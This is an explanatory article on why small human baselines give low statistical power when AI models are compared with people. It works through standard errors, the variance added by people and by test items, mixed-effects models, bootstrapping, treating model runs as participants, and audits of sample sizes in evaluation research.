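# Statistical power of small human baselines in comparisons of AI with people

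## What a human baseline is and what it is used to show

A human baseline is data from people on the same task as an AI model, which researchers use as the standard of comparison. It helps them interpret the model's score, since 85% correct is a poor result on a test where most people get nearly everything right but a remarkable one where most people get half. Many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, 146 papers present a human baseline on their task and 305 do not. How much a baseline can show depends on how many people took part, who they were and how many questions they answered.

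In an invented study, researchers write 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Five graduate students from their department and one language model answer all of them. The students get 78%, 81%, 84%, 86% and 91% right, an average of 84%. The model gets 85%. The researchers report that the model "matches humans".

One real example is *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos. Five annotators answered 300 questions each, and 85.27% of their 1,500 pooled answers were correct. The paper gives no interval around that figure. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.68% on the full set of 1,000 questions. The model's score is an average over eight capabilities, and the human score calculated the same way is 84.82%. The paper presents the human score only as a measure of how accurately people answer, but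 a reader who compares the two will easily conclude that the model now performs as well as people.

### Human-level and human-like

A claim that a model "matches humans" may mean any of three things. The first is that the model scores higher than people, in which case the data must show a gap too large to put down to chance. The second is that it scores the same, which is harder to show because the data must rule out every gap large enough to matter, and failing to find a gap does not do this. The third, which average scores cannot settle, is that the model answers in the same way as people, choosing the same wrong options and being uncertain on the same questions.

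Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level from human-like performance. Human-level performance means that a system equals or exceeds human accuracy on a task. Human-like performance means that it shows similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population. Either can occur without the other. A program may solve mathematics problems as accurately as people by methods no person would use, and a system that makes mistakes where people do may be human-like even though it is less accurate. Ying and colleagues apply "human-like" only to behavior, so a system could be human-like in their sense even if its internal workings were nothing like a person's.

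In the invented study, the total scores of 85% for the model and 84% for the average student don't show whether the two miss the same questions. The model gets 75 questions wrong, and a student with the average score gets 80 wrong. They might have no errors in common, or the student might have missed all 75 of the questions the model missed. If their errors were independent, they would share about 12.

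In *PsycheMME*, people and models may likewise have quite different strengths despite near-equal totals. On questions about timing, meaning whether and when to speak up or hold back, the human annotators were right 79% of the time. The best of eight proprietary models got 48 of the 72 timing questions right, or 67%. The human figure is based on only 35 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

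Which kind of similarity matters depends on the task. Proving theorems and predicting protein structures have correct answers, and Ying and colleagues note that copying human errors in such tasks may even do harm. Judgments of humor or moral permissibility have no such standard, so they argue that AI should be compared with the spread of human answers. A benchmark with one "correct" label per question discards that spread. When they gave 117 people items from nine such benchmarks, many gave graded answers that no single label could capture.

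### The statistical terms, with numbers

Each of the five students in the invented study is a participant. Researchers usually call participants raters when they judge texts or images instead of taking a test. Each of the 500 questions is an item, and one person's response to one item is a rating, so the study has 2,500 ratings. These provide limited evidence for a claim about people in general, because they all come from five individuals, and asking those five more questions would not show how a sixth person might do.

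The population is everyone the claim is about. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends thinking of a true effect as the one that an infinitely large sample would show, so researchers have to say who would be in that sample. In the invented study, five graduate students represent "humans", a population of about eight billion. Even careful proposals disagree about the right population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed at Google DeepMind, proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes calibrating scores against the whole world population, because the meaning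 of "human-level" otherwise changes with the benchmark and the people in the sample. A score of 85% could be below the average for educated adults but above the world average.

The students' average of 84% is an estimate of the population's average, and five other students would have given a different estimate. The standard error measures how much such an average varies between samples. To calculate it, we start with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and divide by the square root of the number of people. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and dividing by the square root of 5 (2.24) gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Because of the square root, going from 10 to 40 participants only halves the standard error, according to the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?*.

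A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the population's true average. For five people, it extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the estimate (the multiplier falls toward 1.96 in large samples). Here the interval is 84% plus or minus 6 points, or roughly 78% to 90%. The model's 85% could therefore be anywhere from 7 points above the population's average to 5 points below it.

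This calculation treats the students as a random sample of the population, though they were not. It also treats the questions as fixed, but a different 500 would have changed both scores, which adds another source of error. The five annotators in *PsycheMME* scored much closer together, between 84.33% and 86.67%, so the same calculation gives an interval of about 84% to 87%. That narrow interval may reflect real precision, but five people can score alike either because people in general do or because they all came from the same place, and it is impossible to tell which from their scores alone.

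Some comparisons use the spread of human scores as well as the average. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. In the invented study, the model beats three of the five students, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. The study could not support a claim that the model reaches the 99th percentile, because with five people the percentage can change only in steps of 20 points.

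A significance test gives the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. The observed gap of 1 point is less than half a standard error, and its p-value is about 0.67, so the researchers can truthfully report that they found no significant difference between the model and people.

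The value of that finding depends on how often the test gives a wrong result. Lakens's textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* lists four possible outcomes of a test. The table shows how often each would occur if 100 teams repeated the invented study, each with five new students, and individual scores always had a standard deviation of 5 points.

| True state of affairs | Significant result | No significant result |
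|---|---|---|
| Model and population average are equal | False positive: 5 studies | True negative: 95 studies |
| They differ by 5 points | True positive: 40 studies | False negative: 60 studies |

A false positive is a significant result when there is no true difference. Researchers set its rate in advance, conventionally at 5%. A false negative is a failure to detect a true difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a given size. This study has 40% power to detect a difference of 5 points.

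A statement of a study's power has to include the size of the difference, because the same study has more power to detect large differences than small ones. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In the invented study of five students, it is a little over 8 points; with fifty students and the same spread, it would be about 2. The minimum detectable effect is easy to confuse with the critical effect size, the smallest observed gap that can reach significance, which is about 6 points for the five students. If the true gap were exactly 6 points, nearly half of such studies would miss it. Lakens finds no solid justification for the customary 80% and expects that weighing costs against errors would often lead researchers to aim for 90% or more.

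### Missed differences and exaggerated ones

Studies with low power miss real differences, and the differences that do reach statistical significance tend to be too large, or even in the wrong direction.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how small studies can miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose that 65% of a population prefer dialogue system B to dialogue system A. Researchers ask a sample of people which system they prefer and test whether the split differs from 50-50. More than 80% of such studies will find a significant preference with 100 people, but only about 30% will with 25.

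Small studies that reach significance overstate the preference for B. With 25 people, a standard two-sided test is significant in favor of B only if at least 18 (72%) choose B. The true figure is 65%, so a study of this size cannot both reach significance and report the right figure, and the significant ones report about 76% on average. With 100 people, the threshold drops to 61%, below the true value, and the average significant result is less than 2 points too high. This exaggeration arises even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake, as long as researchers and journals pay attention to significant results and pass over the rest.

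Gelman and Carlin proposed two measures of how statistically significant estimates can mislead. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. Both depend on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error. When the effect is 2.8 standard errors, power is 80%, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12, and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50% (an effect of 2 standard errors), and sign errors become one below about 10% (an effect of 0.65 standard errors).

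A large sample doesn't prevent misleading results if the effect is tiny. For example, a study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters more often than other parents did, 56% of the time against 48%. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 percentage point, but the study's standard error was 3.3 points. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this design would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

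Using a small set of questions lowers power and exaggerates significant differences, just as using a small group of people does. Card and colleagues work through a comparison of two models on a 500-item test, where the better model's true lead is 2 points and the models agree on 90% of items. Power is about 25%, and a significant result typically shows a lead of nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, power rises to almost 80%, and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

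*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that the two measures help neither to design a study properly nor to interpret its results. It recommends instead testing against a minimum effect that matters, reporting the critical effect size, or correcting the estimate for bias. The reply accepts that selecting significant results inflates effects, and the critical effect size shows the same danger more simply. In the invented study, the critical effect size is about 6 points, so if the model's true lead over people were 2 points, a significant result with that spread of scores would have to overstate the lead at least threefold.

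### When a paper hopes to find no difference

Researchers who want to show that their model beats people have a reason to avoid low power, because a study that is too small will probably fail to detect the difference. Researchers who want to show that their model matches people have the opposite incentive. Suppose the population's true average on the 500 questions is 80% and the model scores 85%, so the model is really 5 points better. With twenty students, about 1 study in 100 would fail to detect this difference. With five students, 60 in 100 would fail, and with three students, 82 in 100. If each failure is reported as "the model matches humans", collecting less data makes researchers more likely to get the result they wanted.

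For this reason, a missed difference is more misleading in a claim of similarity than almost anywhere else. Researchers looking for a difference are disappointed by a false negative and may try again with a larger sample, but to researchers looking for similarity it looks like success. *How big a sample do I need?* warns that a p-value above .05 does not show that the null hypothesis of no difference is true, and this applies to the p-value of 0.67 in the invented study.

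Calculating power from the observed gap between a model and people cannot support a claim that the two match. As Card and colleagues explain, power calculated this way only restates the p-value. A useful calculation uses the smallest gap that would matter to someone who relies on the result, chosen independently of the data. If that gap is 5 points, a study with 40% power to detect it cannot show that the model matches people. Showing that would take enough people for an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can exclude a gap of that size.

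## How people and test items each add error

Any comparison with a human baseline, including an equivalence test, needs a correct standard error for the human average. Calculating it from the number of answers alone can make it too small. Suppose that five people answer the same 500 items and average 80%, and that people in this population differ more than the graduate students did, with a standard deviation of 12 points between individuals. Researchers who treat the 2,500 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,500), or 0.8 points, but differences between people alone contribute 12/√5, or 5.4 points.

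Which of these figures a paper uses can reverse its conclusion. A model that scores 85% is six standard errors above the human baseline by the first figure and less than one by the second. If the model's true accuracy equaled the population's average, researchers who used the first figure, 0.8 points, would still report a significant difference in about three studies out of four, because the average of five new people would differ from the population's by more than 1.6 points about that often.

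### Where the error in a human average comes from

The answers are not independent because they share people and items. Each answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, is the sum of four parts: the overall average, a person effect (how much better or worse the person does than average), an item effect (how much easier or harder the item is than average) and a remainder. The remainder combines person-by-item effects, such as a nurse's advantage on a question about hospitals, with residual error, such as a slip or a lucky guess. Separating these two requires more than one answer per person per item.

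Now we average over P people who each answer all I items. One person's effect enters every answer that person gives, so it does not fade as the test gets longer, and only other people's effects can offset it. The average of P independent effects has the variance of one effect divided by P. In the same way, item effects average out only over the I items. The remainder is new for each answer, so it averages out over all P × I answers. The three parts are independent of one another, so their variances add:

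**Variance of the human average = V(people)/P + V(items)/I + V(remainder)/(P × I)**

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives a more general version for data in which some people answer more items than others. It reduces to this formula when everyone answers every item.

In the example, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Person variance is 0.12 squared, or 0.0144. If we assume item difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, item variance is 0.04 and the remainder is 0.1056.

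| Source of error | Variance in one answer | Divided by | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0144 | 5 | 5.4 points |
| Items | 0.0400 | 500 | 0.9 points |
| Person-by-item and residual | 0.1056 | 2,500 | 0.6 points |
| All together | 0.1600 | | 5.5 points |

Differences between people make up only 9% of the variance in a single answer but 96% of the variance in the average of all 2,500 answers. Those 2,500 answers estimate the population's accuracy about as precisely as 53 independent answers would, each from a new person on a new item.

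Adding items cannot remove the error that comes from people. Increasing the items from 500 to 5,000 would lower the standard error only from 5.5 points to 5.4, while keeping 500 items and increasing the people from five to 50 would lower it to 1.9. With 500 people it would be 1.0, mostly from the items. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, which compares research traditions that use many participants and few trials with those that do the reverse, also concludes that adding people gives the greatest power. Testing a few people on many items works best when people differ little. The five annotators in *PsycheMME* scored so much alike that, if they were typical, the choice of questions may well have added more error than the choice of people.

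The earlier calculation for the graduate students avoided the worst mistake because it started from their five total scores. The spread of total scores reflects both the differences between people and the remainder, so dividing it by the square root of the number of people accounts for the first and third terms of the formula and leaves out only the item term.

### When the model answers the same items

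Giving the model and the people the same items reduces the error that items add. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the gap between them changes less than either score does. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) works out which sources of variance affect a comparison in each common experimental design. When different participants work under two conditions but on the same items, the general difficulty of the items drops out of the standard error. The item-by-condition variance, which is how much the gap between the conditions varies from item to item, remains.

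That variance can be large in a comparison of people with a model, because a question that is easy for people may be hard for the model. Suppose the model gets 85% of items right and always answers a given item the same way. If people and the model answered separate sets of 500 items, the choice of items would add 1.8 points of standard error to the gap between their scores. If they answered the same 500 items, and the correlation between how easy an item is for people and whether the model gets it right were 0.5, the choice of items would add 1.4 points.

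Sharing items does nothing about the 5.4 points from people. Five unusually able participants would raise the human average whatever items the model answered.

### Fixed and random effects

Whether the item term belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. A factor is fixed if the study includes every case the claim is about, and random if the cases in the study stand for others that the researchers might have used. The contrast between people and one particular model is fixed. Participants are almost always random, since few readers care about the particular people tested.

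Test items can be a fixed set or a sample from a larger one. If researchers claim only that a model passed this year's licensing exam, the exam's questions are fixed and the item term disappears. If they claim that the model understands social situations, their 500 questions are a sample of those they could have written, and the item term has to stay. Judd and colleagues describe a common mistake in memory research, in which experimenters average each participant's scores over a word list and analyze only the averages. The result may hold for new participants, but there is no assurance that it holds for new words, and assuming that it does can produce far more false positives than the nominal 5%.

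Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, examined five common designs that sample both people and items. They found that when all participants respond to the same sample of items, power typically levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the items and may be low.

Judd and colleagues plot a case in which every participant responds to all the items, which are split evenly between two conditions. The true difference between conditions is half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect, and items account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, power cannot exceed about 20% with eight items, or about 70% with 32, even with a million participants.

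Small human baselines usually have many items and few people, and the small number of people limits their power however many items they use. Even with unlimited items, a study with five people and a standard deviation of 12 points between them has about 11% power to detect a true gap of 5 points and about 30% power to detect one of 10 points.

### Mixed-effects models and bootstrapping

Real datasets are rarely as complete as the example, because people skip questions or see only some of them. Researchers therefore often estimate the sources of error with a mixed-effects model, a regression with both fixed and random effects. The data have one row per answer, labelled with the person, the item and whether a human or the AI gave the answer. The model estimates the average gap between people and the AI as a fixed effect. It also estimates how much people vary, how much items vary and how much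 the gap varies across items, all of which affect the standard error of the gap. A logistic version suits answers that are either right or wrong.

The analysis has to match the design. Judd and colleagues have seen published papers that analyze shared items as if each participant had received a separate set. This effectively ignores item variance and brings back the false positives that the method is meant to prevent.

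Researchers can use the same kind of model to plan a study. Card and colleagues simulated experiments in which raters score texts from two systems. This required seven quantities: the baseline score, the true difference between the systems, the residual variance, and the variance across raters and across items in both the average score and the difference between systems. A simulation that treated all raters as identical could overstate power. Published papers rarely report how much raters vary, so Card and colleagues estimated it from several large datasets, some with as many as 20 ratings per item.

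Five people provide little information about how much people vary, and no regression can change that, although the software will still print a single estimate. If five scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from about 7 to 34 points, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

Bootstrapping is an alternative that needs fewer assumptions. A computer draws a new dataset from the real one with replacement, so that some observations appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of these averages serves as the standard error. But if the computer draws single answers, it repeats the coin-toss mistake, and the standard error in the example is again 0.8 points.

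The usual remedy is to resample people and items separately, with replacement, and keep the sampled people's answers to the sampled items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this with people who respond to words. If a sample includes a participant twice and a word three times, every response by that participant to that word counts six times. All the responses from a harsh rater or to a hard item then enter or leave the dataset together, as they would if researchers repeated the study with new people and items.

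In a dataset of more than 100 million movie ratings from Netflix, Owen calculated that a bootstrap that resamples single ratings would understate the variance due to customers by a factor of about 646 and the variance due to movies by a factor of about 56,200. Resampling customers and movies separately slightly overstates the variance. The statistician Peter McCullagh had already proved that no bootstrap gives the exact variance for data of this kind.

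With only five people, however, drawing people and items separately understates the standard error. Every draw comes from the same five people, so in the example the bootstrap gives a standard error of about 5.0 points instead of 5.5. The usual bootstrap interval is narrower still, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating a population's spread from five scores.

### What changed when researchers tracked raters

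Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores the fact that one person rates many items. They needed datasets with many ratings per item and a lasting identifier for each rater, which few public benchmarks provide, and they found three:

- DICES has 350 conversations with chatbots, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one.
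- The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. It comes in batches of 20 comments, with the same raters for a whole batch.
- D3code has 4,554 texts, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

Pandita and colleagues drew simulated human ratings from each dataset, then drew ratings for two imaginary AI models. Model A's ratings came from the same pool of human ratings, so it was a perfect imitation of the raters. Model B's ratings came from the same pool, but the simulation replaced a fixed share of them at random, which made it slightly worse. A sound test with enough data should find that A is closer to people than B. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and 1 to 100 ratings per item. They compared the models on eight measures, including accuracy against the raters'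 most common label and the average error in predicting the share of raters who chose each label.

The ratings were drawn in three ways. The first draws items and a single panel of raters, and uses that panel for every item. The second draws raters separately for each item from the people who rated it, without tracking anyone across items. A harsh rater then affects one item at a time, and the differences between raters average out over the whole dataset like residual error. The third, for data in batches, draws batches, then items within each batch and one panel of raters per batch.

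On DICES, with 30% of model B's ratings replaced and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across items and 0.019 when it did not. Both are significant at the 5% level. In other settings, tracking raters changed the conclusion or the number of ratings needed. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference between the models became significant.

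| Dataset, and share of model B's ratings replaced | Measure | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 30% | Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, 30% | Error in label shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, 20% | Accuracy | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES, 20% | Error in label shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, 30% | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, 30% | Error in label shares | 500 | 1,000 |
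| Toxicity, 20% | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, 20% | Error in label shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |

On the toxicity data, tracking raters within batches raised the budget needed for accuracy fivefold. Such multiples are rough because the simulations tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. Tracking also tended to raise the best number of ratings per item, for example from 40 to 100 for the error in label shares on DICES. Pandita and colleagues analyzed D3code only without tracking, so it can't be included in this comparison. When they cut DICES to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those of the toxicity data, which they suggest may be due to the small number of raters in both.

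The p-values are optimistic because, for each budget, the paper reports the lowest one among all the numbers of ratings per item that it tried. The larger simulated datasets also reuse the same people and items many times. A budget of 50,000 ratings on DICES exceeds the 43,050 that the raters gave, and Pandita and colleagues call this kind of oversampling an imperfect substitute for collecting more. Neither problem is likely to explain why tracking raised the required budget, since each affects both kinds of analysis. The simulations compare one model with another, but a comparison of a model with people depends on the same human ratings and has the same problem.

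### Runs of a model are not participants

Dependence also arises on the model's side. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers in different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Runs are easy to produce, and some researchers collect hundreds and analyze them like participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, calls its runs "LLM-participants" and resampled groups of 5 to 60 per model to see how precise its estimates would be.

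Such a calculation is valid for the average behavior of one model under one set of instructions, but it cannot show how other instructions would change that behavior. The same study's calculation used data from an earlier wording of the prompt, on the untested assumption that the new wording would produce the same variability.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) gives the example of treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. This mistake, called pseudoreplication, produces confidence intervals that are much too narrow. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises researchers to decide before the study what counts as one independent unit, and then either average within units or use a method that accounts for the dependence within them, such as a mixed-effects model.

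A large number of runs can even hide the uncertainty about people. Suppose the five people with a standard deviation of 12 points are compared with 240 runs of a model whose total score has a standard deviation of only 1 point. The standard two-sample t-test pools the two variances and gives almost all the weight to the 240 runs, so it puts the standard error of the gap at 0.8 points. Welch's t-test, which keeps the variances separate, gives 5.4. With a single run the correct figure would be 5.5, so the other 239 runs reduce the standard error by only about 0.1 points.

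Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared 115 people with 240 separate instances of each of four models. Each participant or instance read 16 cases and judged on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. In one case, a visitor wears brand-new shoes into an apartment that bans shoes to keep the floor clean, which violates the text of the rule but not its purpose. Half the design used published cases, and half used new ones written after the models' training data ended.

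The analysis used mixed-effects models with a random effect for each participant or AI model instance, so it did not treat 16 answers from one source as independent. People gave the text of a rule less weight in the new cases than in the published ones (p = 0.036). All four AI models shifted in the same direction (p < 0.001 for each).

The smaller p-values do not mean that the shift was more reliable in models than in people in general. Nunes and colleagues tuned each model's temperature to match the human spread of answers as closely as possible, but the average standard deviation for a single case was still only 0.59 points for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 1.16 for people. With about half the spread and twice as many instances as participants, the Claude average is nearly three times as precise as the human average. A shift the same size as the human one could therefore have produced a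 p-value far below 0.001. That precision depends on the temperature setting and the number of runs the researchers chose, neither of which has a counterpart in a human population.

Repeated runs estimate how often a particular version of a model gives each answer at a given prompt and temperature, and how much its total score would change if researchers ran the same test again. They do not estimate the effect of a new prompt, which can be far larger. Lin cites experiments in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

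Nunes and colleagues tested part of this in a second experiment, with four newer models, four versions of the instructions and a reversed answer scale. These changes significantly affected the models' judgments, but the text and purpose of a rule still mattered under every version. Across all combinations, the correlation between a model's average judgments and people's had a median of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.775. This is better evidence that the similarity is stable than any number of repeated runs with one prompt. But both experiments used only four scenarios, each in a published and a new version, so a claim about rules in general rests on a very small sample. A claim about language models in general would likewise need a sample of models, and repeated runs of the same four do not enlarge that sample.

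## How often published comparisons are underpowered

Researchers usually call a study underpowered if it has less than 80% power to detect a difference that matters. Counting such studies is hard because an auditor has to decide how large a difference matters in each one and know how much people and items vary, which papers rarely report. Most audits therefore record simpler things, such as how many people and items a study used and whether a power analysis determined its sample size.

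Most audits also look at studies in which people compare the outputs of two AI systems and rate which is better. These studies are only indirect evidence about human baselines, for which people take the test themselves. Both kinds of study rely on small groups of people and have the same sources of error, but the differences they need to detect may not be the same size. None of the audits below estimates how many comparisons of a model with people are underpowered, or gives such a rate for papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

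### People who rate the outputs of two systems

Card and colleagues examined papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on natural language processing (NLP). In 41 papers where people scored texts on a rating scale, they found 117 comparisons of a new system with the best existing one. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common number of ratings per item was three, in 57% of cases. Many papers omitted basic details. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34% of the comparisons, the number of raters for 28%, and the number of items for 7%.

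Card and colleagues simulated such studies with typical variation among raters and items. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, was underpowered unless the true difference was at least about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with less variation, a study with 100 items needed at least ten ratings per item to detect a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

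The simulations show that the usual design cannot reliably detect small differences. They do not show how many of the 117 comparisons missed a real difference, because that depends on the true differences, which are unknown. The reported differences are a poor guide to the true ones because small studies exaggerate the effects they find. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this exaggeration and found that smaller studies reported slightly larger differences, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance (p = 0.32).

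Card and colleagues audited comparisons between AI models, involving no people. They collected claims that a new model had beaten an older one on automatically scored tests of language understanding, and predicted the power of each comparison from the results of the others. Only 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power. On the smallest test, which had 147 items, the minimum detectable effect was 5.3 percentage points, while papers that claimed an improvement reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

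*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated power from human ratings of news summaries. It grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their automatic scores, which measured the share of words in a reference summary that also appeared in the system's summary. Recent studies had typically asked people to rate 50 to 100 summaries, which gave 80% power only when the systems' scores differed by more than 5 points. When the scores differed by 1 to 2 points, power was about 20% with 100 summaries and about 50% with 500.

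*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of sample sizes, suggests that planning has not improved much. It covers 284 papers from six NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts, such as summaries, dialogues and stories. None of the papers used a power analysis to choose a sample size, and only 9% reported statistical metrics. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 170 items and three raters. The smallest study had ten items and the largest had 23,040.

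The two audits selected papers differently, so the increase from 100 or fewer items in most 2019 comparisons to a median of 170 may not be progress. The number of raters, which limits precision however many items they judge, is no higher. Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, adequately or not, so they probably overlooked few power analyses. They found none in 284 papers, so the share of this literature that reports one is unlikely to exceed about 1%, though some research teams may have run one without reporting it.

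The same audit comes closest to covering alignment research, with 26 of its 284 papers on safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). None of the 284 used a power analysis, but with only 26 papers on these topics, the true share of such papers that use one could be as high as 11%. A study without a power analysis may still be large enough, since a team can recruit plenty of people without calculating how many it needs.

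Other audits show why outsiders often cannot calculate a comparison's power. *Better than Random* (2024) surveyed 1,404 papers and found 270 in which people judged only some of the test items. Up to 39.3% of these did not explain how the researchers had chosen the items. If the researchers chose examples that showed their system at its best, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

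For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers consistently gave less detail about tasks in which people evaluated a model than about tasks in which they helped build a dataset. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after that. The search favored papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting in the wider literature may be worse.

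### How many preference judgments are enough

Many evaluations ask people which of two outputs they prefer, and the required sample size for these is easy to calculate. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) leaves out ties and measures the difference between two models by the preference margin, which is how far the share of people who prefer one model is from 50%. If 60% of judgments favor model B, the margin is 0.10.

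If people had no preference, the share choosing B in n independent judgments would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. To reach significance at the 5% level, the observed margin must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For 90% of studies to get past that point, the true margin must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, which makes 3.24. Setting the margin equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives:

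**n = 2.63 / margin²**

For 80% power the numerator is 1.96 instead of 2.63. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of judgments needed.

| Share who prefer the better model | Margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 22 | 29 |

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. The analysis covers 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments each. The median margin was 0.321, large enough to detect with 26 judgments. A quarter of the pairs had margins below 0.190, which need at least 73 judgments to detect, and a tenth had margins below 0.082, which need at least 395. Six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less.

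In the introduction, Lee writes that margins of up to 0.10 imply at least 500 judgments for 90% power. By the paper's formula, a margin of 0.10 requires only 263. The figure of 500 fits the median margin of 0.072 among the six closest pairs, which requires 506 judgments. About half of those pairs therefore need more than 500 judgments, and the rest need between 263 and 506.

Lee also concludes that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers typically collect. The Chatbot Arena data do not support this for the 34 pairs. At a margin of 0.10, 196 judgments give 80% power, so the 200 or more that each pair received were enough for at least 28 of them. Lee believes that clear differences attract more judgments, so these pairs may not be typical. In two other datasets, 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of those between code generators had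 margins of 0.10 or less. How many comparisons are underpowered therefore depends heavily on how similar the models are, and the models people most want to compare are often close rivals.

Lee suggests that a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts makes differences easier to detect. MT-Bench uses such a set, and preferences varied less from prompt to prompt there than on Chatbot Arena. But the median margin on MT-Bench was slightly smaller, at 0.285, and three of its 15 pairs of models had margins of 0.10 or less.

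All these numbers are best cases because the formula assumes independent judgments. Lee found almost no correlation between judgments of the same prompt, but Chatbot Arena prompts rarely recur, so there was little correlation to find. The check does not cover correlation between votes by the same person. Even a tiny correlation can matter when the margin is small. If every pair of judgments had a correlation of 0.001, an unlimited number of them would carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. That is fewer than the 1,051 needed at a margin of 0.05, so no number of judgments would be enough.

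The formula is also useful for judging other studies. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested methods meant to make chatbots better at inferring what a user thinks and feels. They randomly assigned 100 people to one of two model families and had each person rank replies from different versions of the model in three rounds. They concluded that the improvements are often too subtle for users to notice. With about 50 people per family and one overall preference per person, a comparison of two versions would have 80% power only if about 70% of people preferred the same one. The three rounds add some information, but rankings from the same person are not independent, so a real but modest preference could easily go undetected.

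### Models compared with people

There is much less evidence on human baselines themselves. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had a category for tasks that measure human performance, but found too few to include in their comparison of trends. The figures from *Measuring what Matters* given earlier count benchmarks with a human baseline of any size.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In ten papers (20.4%), human experts scored the models' answers. These figures don't show how many people took the tests for comparison.

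Individual studies cannot show how often comparisons are underpowered, but they do show how much the human samples vary and how hard it can be to tell which number matters. In research on moral judgment, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with people on 500 ethical questions. Three people answered each question, drawn from a pool of only five. A sixth person with unusual views could have changed many of the majority answers, even though 500 questions and 1,500 human answers may look like a large baseline to a reader.

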